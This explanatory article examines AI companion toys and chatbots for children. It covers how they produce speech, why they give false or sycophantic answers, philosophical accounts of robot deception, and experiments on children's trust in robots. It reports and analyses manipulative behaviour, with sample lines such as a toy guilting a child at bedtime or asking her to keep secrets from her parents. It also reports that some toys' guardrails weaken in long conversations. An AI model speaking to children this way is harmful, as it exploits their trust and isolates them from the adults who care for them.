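# Companion robots and conversational agents for children: trust, honesty and manipulative dialogue

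## What child-facing companions are and how they produce speech

A companion agent is a toy, robot or chatbot designed to hold an ongoing, friend-like conversation with its user. Until a few years ago, most talking dolls could only play back sentences that a writer had prepared. Toy makers have since connected plush animals and small robots over the internet to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models generate text from patterns in a very large body of writing. The toys can therefore respond to almost anything a child says, and no one at the company reads the response before the child hears it.

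### Toys, robots and apps

Talking toys are the simplest of these products. They are stuffed animals or plastic figures with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Alilo markets one such toy, the Smart AI Bunny, for children as young as 3, and its chatbot costs $4.99 a month. Social robots add movement and usually a face. Miko 3 rolls on wheels and shows its eyes on a screen, and its maker aims it at children aged about 5 and up.

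Companion apps have no body. On Character.AI, for example, users write to invented characters or make up their own. The company accepted users aged 13 and over until November 2025, when it closed open-ended chat to minors. General chatbots can fill the same role. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion, but in August 2026 it introduced a default mode for users under 18. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards. A watchdog group finds most don't* (2026) reports that testers found the chatbot talks to teenagers like a friend.

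An AI toy's listed age is a poor guide to who will use it. A coalition of child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, at prices from $29 to $499. Daily Voice reports that many of the listings promoted toys for 3-year-olds while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), notes that companies market AI toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the models behind adult chatbots, which OpenAI and others did not at the time recommend for children.

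### How many children use them

Sales figures for AI toys are unreliable. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, gives an estimate of 22 million sold worldwide in 2025. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* values AI toys at nearly $35 billion. If both figures described one year's sales, the average toy would have cost about $1,600, so the dollar figure must cover something much broader.

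In December 2025 Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged 0 to 8. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 15% had already bought an AI toy and another 10% definitely planned to. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), from the UK's national standards body, BSI, gives a far higher figure of 50% for children up to 16. But BSI's survey asked about "AI enabled" toys and learning devices together, including tablets. The 15% figure is probably closer for talking toys, though it counts purchases rather than toys still in use.

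Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend on what counts as a "companion". *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. Pew also found that 9% had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Yet a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of the same age group found that 72% had interacted with an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

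The reported share of teenagers who use companions looks oddly high, because it exceeds Pew's share who use any chatbot. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* cites a possible explanation from Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher on teenagers and technology, that some respondents may have counted any chatbot as a companion. The companion survey also found that 33% had used companions for social interaction and relationships. So perhaps two thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, and between an eighth and a third have turned to one for company or support. Use among children of about 9 to 12 is less clear. The child-safety non-profit Thorn found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, according to Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026), but that figure combines fourth-graders with students about to leave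 school.

### From recorded lines to generated speech

Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015, shows how the older design worked. The child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software chose one of roughly 8,000 lines that writers had composed and an actress had recorded. My Friend Cayla, a doll from the same period, worked through a phone app and combined scripted lines with facts looked up online. (German regulators banned Cayla in 2017 as a concealed listening device.)

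Scripted dolls often responded with the wrong line. Their lines could also be dishonest, since a writer could have a doll say that it missed the child. But a person had chosen each line in advance, and a parent or regulator could in principle have read them all.

A language model has no such list. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* quotes PIRG's observation that these toys "won't typically respond the same way twice". This makes conversation livelier, but it also means that a safety check that gets ten acceptable answers to a question can't guarantee that the eleventh will be acceptable.

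### One question, from microphone to voice

Suppose that a five-year-old whose goldfish has died asks a toy rabbit, "Is my fish sleeping?"

A toy must first record the child's question. The four toys that Murray and colleagues bought did this in several ways. One recorded while the user held a button, another started recording at a set word and continued for 10 seconds after speech stopped, and a third listened all the time. A small child may release the button too early and cut off the last word. The toy that was always listening surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. Even with a clear recording, a toy may not be able to tell who is speaking. Spichak reports that University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 children play with a toy called Gabbo and found that it could not always distinguish child from parent.

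Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Many young children say "fis" for "fish", and the software might write down "face". Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a hands-on review of three AI toys, notes that such systems perform differently with accents and with speakers who are still developing articulation. In one trial, a tester said they were sitting down next to Miko 3, and the robot's software mistook the words for a song title. When the model receives only the transcript, nothing marks a misheard word as less certain than a correct one. Some newer models take in audio directly, which merges this step with the later one, but a child's "fis" is still just as unclear.

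Before the question reaches the model, the company's software puts instructions ahead of it that the child never sees. These may give the rabbit its name and manner, state the child's age, list subjects to avoid and include notes from earlier conversations. Mistakes at this stage come from how the instructions are written. For example, instructions to stay cheerful and to avoid the subject of death would leave the model with no good answer to a question about a dead goldfish.

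The model might now reply that fish do sleep, with their eyes open, and that this one will wake up soon for breakfast. Fish do sleep that way, but the claim that this one will wake up is false. The model could not detect the error, because the text gave no sign of it and the model has no view of the bowl. The model's replies also reflect what its original developer trained into it. Miiloo toys run on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Spichak reports that they reprimand a child who asks why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. A toy can follow such a rule even if the toy company did not write it or know about it.

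A filter, typically a second program, then checks the child's words, the reply or both for forbidden content. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies on young people and AI, cites a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky exchanges. Filters can also react to harmless exchanges. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", it answered with a "friendly reminder" to keep to the guidelines, which reads like a stock safety message triggered by mistake. The goldfish reply would probably pass, because filters of this kind look for dangerous or adult subjects, not false statements about a pet.

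Last, a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The obvious faults are delays and freezes, and Common Sense Media encountered both. A less obvious fault is tone. An adult who is guessing tends to slow down or hesitate, while a synthetic voice can deliver a guess and a fact in the same warm, even manner. The child could still hear that the fish is going to wake up even if every component worked as designed.

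### Why the answers come out false or agreeable

A language model starts its training by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, which rewards sentences that resemble what people write. People mostly write true things about common subjects, so a plausible sentence about them is usually true. On rare or detailed subjects, a plausible sentence is more likely to be false. In Common Sense Media's review, the toy Bondu named iron as the Milky Way's most abundant element with a double-digit atomic number. The correct answer is neon, but iron is a plausible guess because it is nearly as abundant, and Bondu's sentence was as grammatical as the correct one would have been.

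Later training can make guessing worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers mostly grade models like exam candidates, with a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that fluent language creates, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Anthropomorphism is the wider habit of attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to things that are not human. Freire and colleagues suggest that knowing the speaker is a computer may not be enough to stop it.

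Agreeableness has a separate cause. After the first stage, developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind people prefer. People like helpful and polite answers, but they also like hearing that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. The resulting tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests is called sycophancy. Instructing a toy to act as the child's friend also encourages this tendency. Brookings contrasts the ever-compliant toy with real 3- and 4-year-olds, who comply far less readily.

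Companies use guardrails, meaning instructions, filters and training, to try to restrict what a companion may say. Guardrails can weaken as a conversation goes on, partly because of how models read text. At each turn the software gives the model the hidden instructions followed by the conversation so far. Five hundred words of instructions make up most of that text in the first minute, but only about a twentieth of it after ten thousand words of chat. The model also continues patterns, so going along with one slightly unsuitable request can lead it to go along with others. If the conversation grows to more text than the model can take in at once, the software has to cut or summarise the older parts.

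Observations are consistent with these mechanisms but do not show which matters most. According to Daily Voice, PIRG's testers found in 2026 that the filters of two toys became less reliable in longer conversations. Freire and colleagues cite work in which accuracy also declined over many turns. But another toy PIRG tested that year, the Kumma teddy bear, cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long.

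How long conversations run depends partly on how the company charges. Each reply costs it a little in computing, so a firm that sells a toy once and charges nothing afterwards loses money with every chat. A firm that charges for use earns money from chats instead, and one that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep the child attached until the next renewal. Common Sense Media found subscriptions, virtual coins and, in some products, a cap on free use of 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages. Common Sense Media calls this exploitation of children's attachment. The features alone don't show what the designers intended, since someone who only wanted a lively toy might also have it speak up after a silence, but usage fees and subscriptions give companies an incentive to keep children engaged whatever the designers intended.

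### What children of 3, 6, 10 and 14 understand

Whether any of this misleads a child depends on what the child knows about pretending, lying and other people's minds. The ages given here are approximate, and children of the same age differ a good deal.

Three-year-olds pretend easily, and a child who pours imaginary tea does not expect a wet table. They find false beliefs much harder to understand. In the classic test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out. When asked where the boy will look, most 3-year-olds point to where the chocolate really is. Children this age tell simple lies themselves, but a child who does not yet understand that someone can hold a false belief has little reason to suspect that a speaker is trying to create one.

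AI toys also change how children pretend. In The Mining Journal's *Advocates warn parents about AI toys* (2025), the paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind points out that a child playing with an ordinary toy imagines both sides of the conversation. An AI toy supplies its own side, so the child no longer makes up the whole game. Common Sense Media holds that children aged 5 and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people.

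Most 6-year-olds pass the chocolate test and know that people lie, though they may still call an honest mistake a lie. They don't yet pay much attention to a speaker's motives. Candice Mills and Frank Keil reported in 2005 that children of about 7 or 8 discounted claims that served the speaker's interests, while kindergartners did not. A 6-year-old may therefore know that a toy can be wrong without considering who benefits from what it says.

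By 10, children generally use the speaker's intention to distinguish lies from mistakes, jokes and white lies, and they know that advertisements are meant to sell. Applying that knowledge during an enjoyable conversation is harder. At 14, they can reason about mixed motives and business models much as adults do. Teenagers are also especially sensitive to acceptance and rejection, so a companion's claim to care about them may affect them more than a wrong answer about chemistry.

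All of this research concerns human speakers, and a talking rabbit does not fit its categories neatly. The designer who made the rabbit say "I missed you" may regard the sentence as part of a game. A 10-year-old may too, but a 3-year-old, who often plays pretend but did not start this game, may believe it.

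## When a companion's words deceive or manipulate a child

A 3-year-old who believes that her toy rabbit missed her is mistaken. Whether the rabbit deceived her depends on what deception requires. Philosophers disagree about that, but many think it requires intent. Thomas Carson, for instance, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. By that standard, a company that only wanted to amuse children has not deceived them, even if many believe that the rabbit missed them.

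The robot ethicists Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, drop the requirement of intent and look at the person who ends up with the false belief. One of their examples comes from dementia care, where staff give residents ordinary baby dolls as a comfort. Toy makers designed the dolls for children's play, yet many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some try to feed it or offer it their own bed. Sharkey and Sharkey count this as deception although nobody planned it. (New York's consumer law likewise turns on whether a practice is likely to mislead and does not require proof that the seller meant it to.)

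Taken alone, this would make deception far too common. Many young children think the moon follows their car, and nobody has deceived them. The rabbit is different because people chose its voice, name and manner, and they could have foreseen what a small child would make of them. Sharkey and Sharkey apply roughly this limit to blame, holding that developers and sellers bear some responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen. Deception will therefore mean causing a false belief by words, behaviour or design, with or without intent. A lie is narrower, a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Deception also has to succeed, so the same sentence can deceive a 3-year-old but not her 10-year-old brother, who takes it as part of a game.

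Manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting an emotion or weakness instead of giving them reasons. It can be done without saying anything false, since "Grandma will cry if you don't kiss her" may be true. Not every appeal to feeling is manipulative. Telling a girl who has hit her brother that he is crying gives her a reason to stop. The philosopher Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that a manipulator tries to push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks would suit the situation. For example, guilt is a fitting response to hitting one's brother but not to going to bed on time.

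### What a toy can mislead a child about

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher holds that a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates people's expectations of such signals, usually because the signal is false or misleading, and doing so serves some further end of the robot or a third party. The signal can be a sentence, a gesture or a facial expression. Danaher then classifies deceptions by what they are about.

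External state deception is deception about the world outside the robot. A toy that tells a child her dead goldfish will wake up for breakfast deceives her in this way, provided that somebody had a purpose behind the reply, such as keeping the conversation cheerful. Danaher finds this kind of deception philosophically unremarkable, because the rules that apply to a person who says such things should also apply to a robot. It still matters a good deal to young children, who can check very little of what they hear.

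In superficial state deception, a robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it says "I missed you" or has painted eyes that seem to look at the child. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability that it has. Danaher gives the example of a robot that turns its eyes away from a user while a concealed camera keeps recording. A similar example for children would be a robot rabbit whose eyes are closed while its microphone is on.

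Children may not know what happens to the speech a toy records. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* describes a 2017 case in which hackers were able to access 2 million voice recordings of children and parents, which the maker of a soft toy called CloudPets had stored with weak protection. But in the experiment behind *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, children did notice the breach of privacy when a robot revealed in conversation that it had private information about them. Whether they minded varied with age and gender.

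A robot can also hide the person controlling it. *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2015) describes two situations that arose during studies with children: children telling secrets to robots, and deception about whether a robot was acting by itself. Researchers often control a robot remotely while participants believe it runs on its own, a method known as Wizard of Oz. MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends* describes one case from the operator's side. In a Boston preschool in 2013, a researcher hid in a kitchenette with a laptop and microphone and spoke to 17 children through a small fluffy robot called Mox, using software to raise the pitch of the voice. A child who whispered a secret to Mox would have told it to an adult in the next room. A robot that runs on a language model needs no hidden operator, but it may still send the whisper to a company's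 server, leaving the child similarly mistaken about who is listening.

Danaher regards concealment as the most serious of the three and calls it betrayal. The argument borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying bread, which carry few obligations, and thick ones, such as family and friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites the user into a thick relation, so it can't escape these duties by pointing out that the friend is a robot. Danaher accepts that a robot may owe loyalty to several users at once, which complicates matters in a family, where a toy has both a child who talks to it and parents who may read the transcripts. The parents may have good reasons to read them, but the toy conceals something from the child unless somebody has told her that they can.

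Danaher's categories also overlap. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues report an objection from Henrik Skaug Sætra, another writer on robot ethics, that people infer a robot's hidden states from its superficial ones. A robot rabbit that says "I love hearing about your day" suggests that it has a feeling and also makes its microphone seem like a friend listening.

Andres Rosero of George Mason University and colleagues asked 498 adults about three types of robot deception, using scenarios that did not involve children. Respondents tended to accept a lie that spared someone pain and to reject lies about the robot's own capabilities, according to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024). Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie, would we be okay with it?* (2024) reports that 23.6% justified a cleaning robot that secretly filmed guests in a rented home, and 27.1% accepted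 a factory robot that complained of soreness.

### Whether "I love you" from a toy is a deception

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom Sharkey and Sharkey follow here, holds that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it doesn't feel love. Its makers may foresee the false belief without intending it, but some encourage it, for example by describing the small robot Cozmo as having "real emotions". Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a companion that always listens, always agrees and puts up with selfish behaviour will leave a child with little practice in the give and take of friendship. They admit this is speculative, since an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a study that replaces children's friends with robots.

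Danaher denies that words of love are deceptive merely because a robot produces them. We can't observe another person's love directly, so we infer it from what the person says and does, and Danaher thinks we should judge a robot by the same evidence. On this view, if a robot consistently behaves in all the ways people normally show love, we have as much reason to treat its love as real as we would a person's. Danaher calls this ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence, not about what goes on inside the machine.

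Toys now on sale do badly on that test. A toy rabbit that says "I love you" can't comfort a child who has fallen down the stairs in another room, and it will say the same to whoever owns it next. Danaher would call such affection incomplete rather than false. But a 4-year-old has learnt the word "love" from her parents and expects a good deal from it, and by Danaher's own definition a signal is deceptive when it breaks the expectations that go with it. The defence of simulated feeling is much less convincing for a talking plush animal than for an imagined robot that behaves like a friend in every respect.

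In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer ask why adults chat politely with machines they know are machines. They propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction, like a statue, a stage role or a puppet. Someone who talks with Kermit the Frog follows two layers at once, playing along with the frog while remaining aware that a puppeteer is moving a piece of cloth and speaking. Theatregoers do the same at *Hamlet*, where the death of Polonius horrifies them even though they know the actor is unharmed.

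Clark and Fischer cite a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, in which 90 participants aged 9 to 15 each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, yet 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer's explanation is that "Robovie" can name either the character, which has feelings, or the machine, which can be sold. If they are right, "I love you" from a toy is a character's line, like a puppet's, and not a lie.

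Other psychologists read the same answers differently. In a published reply, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch argue that children place such machines in a new category between person and object. They cite their own findings that children aged 6 to 10 thought a familiar voice assistant was intelligent and capable of friendship, and that children also said such assistants can't breathe and aren't alive. Another reply, *Social robots as social learning partners* (2023), argues that children treat robots as sources of information rather than as interactive toys. On either view, a child who hears "I love you" from the rabbit is learning something false about it, not pretending.

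Clark and Fischer qualify their claim for young children. By 3 or 4, children can switch between giving stage directions ("Pretend I'm a witch") and acting the part, but they don't distinguish fictional worlds as adults do until 7 or later. Clark and Fischer say it is still an open question what children of each age understand about robots. A reply by Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois partly answers this question. When they asked what belonged inside a humanoid robot, 5-year-olds chose mechanical parts such as gears, while 3-year-olds were as likely to choose biological ones such as a heart, which suggests that many 3-year-olds don't think of the robot as a puppet that someone controls.

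Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares speaking machines to stage magic, an illusion that performer and audience create together. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for audiences who know something about robots but reject it for the very young. Even an older child can lose track of where a game ends, and a human performer can notice this and drop the act. If a father makes a teddy bear growl and his daughter asks whether the bear is really angry, he can hear the change in her voice and answer as himself. If she asks a talking toy rabbit the same question, the answer comes from the model that plays the rabbit, which is still under instructions to stay in character. A line can fairly be called pretence if a child who asks about it in earnest gets a straight answer. If a toy says it is sad and answers "Are you really sad?" with "Yes, very",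 the company can't defend the line as a game.

Knowing that it is a game doesn't remove the emotional pull, either. One critic of the depiction account cites an experiment in which adults had to switch off a robotic cat that pleaded with them not to. They knew it was a robot but still apologised to it. Sætra calls this partial deception, in which a person reacts to the robot as if it were real while consciously knowing that it isn't. A companion can therefore manipulate a child without fully deceiving them.

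### False sentences that nobody wrote

When a language model generates "I missed you", no writer meant anything by it, and it is doubtful whether the model has anything that could be called intent. If deception requires intent, then much of what AI toys get wrong would not count as deception.

Danaher's definition avoids part of this difficulty because the further end can belong to a third party. In the goldfish example, if the company instructed the model to keep children cheerful, the false comfort serves the company's end and counts as deception, but if the model only continued the conversation with a plausible sentence, it made an error. Danaher also borrows the category of bullshitting from the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who describe it as reckless disregard for the truth. The word fits a company that knows its model invents facts and sells it as a teacher for 3-year-olds.

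Deception can also arise without anyone planning it. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of the peppered moth, whose dark form came to dominate in polluted areas because predators overlooked it, without any moth intending to deceive. Training a model can work in a similar way. If a developer keeps adjusting a model towards replies that hold children's attention, and sad farewells hold it well, sad farewells will become more common without anyone asking for them. This mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show that any particular toy maker has trained a product this way. Sharkey and Sharkey also mention an experiment in which robots evolved deceptive signals towards other robots. They still hold people responsible, because people designed the conditions and set the goal.

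A company may also come to intend an effect that it did not originally plan. Suppose it learns from its logs that children put off bedtime when the toy says it will be lonely, and it leaves the behaviour in place. The company has then chosen to keep the sentence, even though it did not write it.

### White lies, Santa Claus and threats to leave

Parents tell children many things that aren't true, and most parents see little wrong with it. Esposito and colleagues describe how the economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy classify lies by who gains. An altruistic white lie helps the hearer but leaves the teller somewhat worse off, a Pareto white lie helps both, and a selfish black lie helps the teller and harms the hearer.

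Santa Claus is the best-known well-meant falsehood. In 1994 Carl Anderson and Norman Prentice reported interviews with 52 children who had stopped believing. Most had worked out the truth for themselves at about 7, and they described mainly positive reactions, while their parents were mainly sad. Belief in Santa ends naturally, and a child who sees through the story joins the people who keep it going for younger children.

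Parents also lie to control behaviour. Gail Heyman and colleagues reported in 2013 that 84% of American parents and 98% of Chinese parents in their samples had done so, often by threatening to leave a child behind in a public place. Such lies may make children less honest, so the fact that they are common is a weak defence, even for parents. In a 2014 experiment with 186 children aged 3 to 7, Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver had an adult lure some of them into a game with a false promise of sweets and then admit the lie. Among the school-aged children, those who had heard the lie were more likely to peek at a forbidden toy afterwards and to lie about it. The younger children did not show this difference.

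Danaher argues that a falsehood about the world is no better or worse because a robot delivers it. That seems right, but a toy's situation is so different from a parent's that applying the same standard will often lead to a different judgment. Parents know the child, will be there when she finds out, have to answer for what they said, and usually want what is good for her. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters. A father who says that the tablet has gone to sleep wants his daughter to sleep, while a company whose toy says that it will be lonely may want her to stay. The toy also says this in thousands of homes at once, to families who believe different things about Santa, God and death.

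Good intentions don't settle whether a robot should be able to deceive. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* discusses whether even keeping dementia patients alive would justify giving a robot that capacity. Language models raise a practical worry. "Tell a kind lie when the truth would hurt" is an easy instruction to write, but the model will apply it in situations the writer never imagined, such as when a child says that an uncle hurts her and asks whether he still loves her.

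The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed that a justifiable lie should survive open discussion among reasonable people, including those whom it would deceive or affect. Most parents would defend the Santa story in such a discussion, but a company is unlikely to tell them openly that its toy will claim to be sad so that their daughter keeps playing. Parents might reasonably let a toy play along with their own Santa story, because the lie remains theirs and they can end it. Without that permission, the toy can avoid lying by saying, "That's a good question for your mum or dad." Permission does much less to justify threats. If it is wrong to frighten a child into eating her dinner by saying that her best friend will leave, a parent's consent doesn't make it right for the toy to say it.

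### Five sentences at bedtime

Suppose a six-year-old has said goodnight and is about to put her toy rabbit on the shelf. The rabbit runs on a language model, and her parents pay for it monthly. At her age, she seldom considers what a speaker stands to gain.

When a toy rabbit tells a child "I'll be sad all night if you go," the claim is false and manipulative. It is false even by Danaher's generous standard, because a toy that sits idle on a shelf until morning does nothing that could count as evidence of sadness. It is manipulative because it makes the child feel guilty about doing what she ought to do. The line would be pretence if she had started the game herself, say by telling the rabbit to pretend to cry when she leaves, as long as a second "goodnight" ended it. If the rabbit cries harder instead, it is pressuring her, even though she started the game.

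The rabbit could instead have said, "I'm a machine, so I don't get sad." This would be legitimate influence, because it is true of today's toys, as far as anyone can tell, and it leaves her free to go to sleep. Experiments are needed to show how much children take in from such statements. But the same reply would be misleading if she had just asked whether the rabbit was recording her. Isaac and Bridewell call this paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. And if the rabbit claimed yesterday to be lonely, one true statement tonight may not correct that impression.

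When an aunt tells a child, "Your drawing is the best in the world," she is telling a harmless white lie or exaggerating in a way everyone understands. A robot rabbit without a camera has never seen the drawing, so the same praise from it is pandering, by which Isaac and Bridewell mean bullshitting in order to flatter. One such remark matters little, but it becomes manipulation if the rabbit then says, "Draw me another one before you sleep." It would also be worse if the child had asked in earnest whether the drawing was good enough for a competition, because she would then be relying on the answer. The rabbit could instead say, "Tell me what you drew," which shows interest without claiming anything false.

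"You promised, and I'm disappointed in you" makes a claim about the past, a claim about a feeling and a judgement of the child. The claim about the past may be true, or the software may have misheard her, or the model may have made the promise up. The disappointment is false in the same way as the sadness. Whether the judgement is manipulative depends on the promise. If she told the rabbit that she would play until nine, the rabbit is manipulating her by blaming her for breaking a promise that nobody should hold a six-year-old to. If she promised her mother that she would brush her teeth, "You said you'd brush your teeth" is an ordinary reminder and legitimate influence, and the rabbit can say it without claiming to be disappointed.

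"Let's keep this between us" is a proposal, so it can't be true or false, but it implies something false. The rabbit can't keep anything between itself and the child if the conversation goes to a company's server and perhaps to an app on her father's phone. This is hidden state deception. It is also manipulation, because it uses her loyalty to a friend to cut her off from the adults who could correct everything else the rabbit has said. Kory Westlund and Breazeal wrote about children who told secrets to robots, which is common in play with any doll, but here the request for secrecy comes from the toy. The request would be acceptable for a birthday present that her father will unwrap on Saturday and her mother already knows about, because that secret has an end and a responsible adult shares it. If the secret has no end, or if "this" is something that frightened her, the request is unacceptable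 whatever the company intended.

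## Experiments on whether children believe a robot

A toy's false statement deceives a child only if she believes it. Psychologists use the term testimony for information that a person gets from what someone else says rather than from their own observation. Most of what a 5-year-old knows about dinosaurs, germs or distant countries comes from testimony. But children believe some speakers more than others, and may discount, for example, those who were wrong before. Psychologists call this selective trust.

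### How the selective trust task works

The standard experiment uses two speakers, whom researchers call informants. A child watches them name things she already knows. One gets every name right, while the other gets every name wrong, for example by calling a ball a chair. The experimenter then brings out something the child has probably never seen, such as a lobster cracker, and asks which informant she would like to ask about it. Each informant gives the object a different made-up name, so she can't already know the answer. The experimenter then asks which name she thinks is right, to measure which informant she believes.

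With human informants, it is well established that preschool children prefer new information from the one who has been right before. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* summarises many experiments that found this.

Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues, in *What? That's Not a Chair!* (2019), ran a version of the task with two robots at a daycare centre in Winnipeg. Both were Naos, a humanoid model about 58 cm tall that is common in this research. They looked and sounded alike, and a research assistant in the room controlled them. One robot named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate correctly, and the other got all four wrong. Then both used the same invented word, such as "ferber", for different objects. The experimenter asked the child for the ferber, and the object the child handed over showed which robot she believed. Each child made four choices.

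A child who guessed would side with the accurate robot about half the time, so the score expected by chance is 50%. One child's score is weak evidence, because a child who guessed on all four choices would still score 75% or more 5 times in 16. A group's average is more informative. The 17 children in the analysis, aged 3 to 5, averaged 70.6%. Their scores had a standard deviation, a measure of how much the children differed from one another, of 32.2 points. Dividing this by the square root of 17 gives a standard error, the typical error in the group's average, of 7.8 points. The average is 2.64 standard errors above chance, and guessing would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. So the children did tend to believe the accurate robot, but the plausible range for the true average is about 54% to 87%, which means the tendency could be slight or very strong.

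Children did not show the same preference in harder versions of the task. In one, both robots called their objects a "gilly" and the experimenter asked for a "cheena". A child who trusts the accurate robot should conclude that its object is the gilly and hand over the other one, but the children's choices did not differ reliably from chance. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that the children may have forgotten which of the two identical robots had made the mistakes. The robots also disagreed about where to put a basket of toys at clean-up time. Eight of the 17 children followed the accurate robot in the first round and four in the second, and the researchers reported no significant preference in either. Children may believe a robot about a word without being more willing to do what it says.

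### What makes a robot believable besides accuracy

Even when young children notice that a machine is accurate, they may not act on it. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes two experiments by Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman at the University of Michigan. In the first, 60 three-year-olds watched videos of a woman talking with two Nao robots, one purple and one orange. Only one robot named familiar objects correctly, and the children preferred to learn new names from that one. This preference was stronger among children who thought the robots could think and decide for themselves.

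The second experiment replaced the robots with two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. A hand pulled a string to start each machine's voice, the same robotic voice as before. This time, 47 three-year-olds recognised which machine had been right, but did not consistently believe it about new objects. Brink and Wellman conclude that children this age trust an accurate machine only if it also seems to have a mind of its own.

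However, the two experiments also differed in that the Naos talked with the woman, while the sea urchins interacted with nobody. Geiskkovitch and colleagues describe earlier work by Judith Danovitch and Reem Alzahabi in which children aged 3 to 5 did rely on the more accurate of two computers. So a robot body isn't strictly necessary, although signs of a mind may help. In *The Minds That Matter*, the type of mind a robot was given affected how intelligent and kind children thought it was and whether they wanted to learn from it.

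Children can also come to believe a robot because it listens well. Breazeal, Harris and colleagues, in *Young children treat robots as informants* (2016), introduced 17 children aged 3 to 5 at a preschool near Boston to two furry robots, one yellow and one green. Neither robot had a record of mistakes, but one looked at whoever was speaking, while the other looked in random directions except when it was talking. Each robot described its favourite animal. Later, the experimenter brought out an unfamiliar animal and asked the children whom they should ask for its name.

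Fourteen of the 17 children chose the attentive robot. After both robots had given a name, 11 children believed the attentive one, 3 believed the other, and 3 gave no answer or insisted on a name of their own. If the children were guessing, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur about 1.3% of the time. For 11 to 3 the figure is 5.7%, which makes that result borderline. The children didn't seem to like the attentive robot better. They gave both robots about the same number of stickers, and most wanted to play with each of them again "a lot". Breazeal and colleagues suggest that the children, perhaps without being aware of it, treated responsiveness as a sign of a better informant. If so, children are more likely to believe an attentive companion, whether or not its answers are true.

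### Robots against people

Experiments that set a robot against a person have given more mixed results. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) paired a Nao robot that named familiar things correctly with a woman who named them incorrectly. Canadian 5-year-olds then learned more new words from the robot, even though they knew that it was mechanical, while 3-year-olds trusted the two equally. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with new children and Cozmo, a small non-humanoid robot.

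*Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more…* (Li and Yow, 2024) reports an experiment with 120 children aged 3 to 5, conducted in Singapore in 2017 and 2018. Each child saw only one informant, either a robot or a human adult, who named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly and then offered names for new ones. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. When the informant had been inaccurate, older children distrusted the robot and the human about equally, but younger children trusted the robot less than the human.

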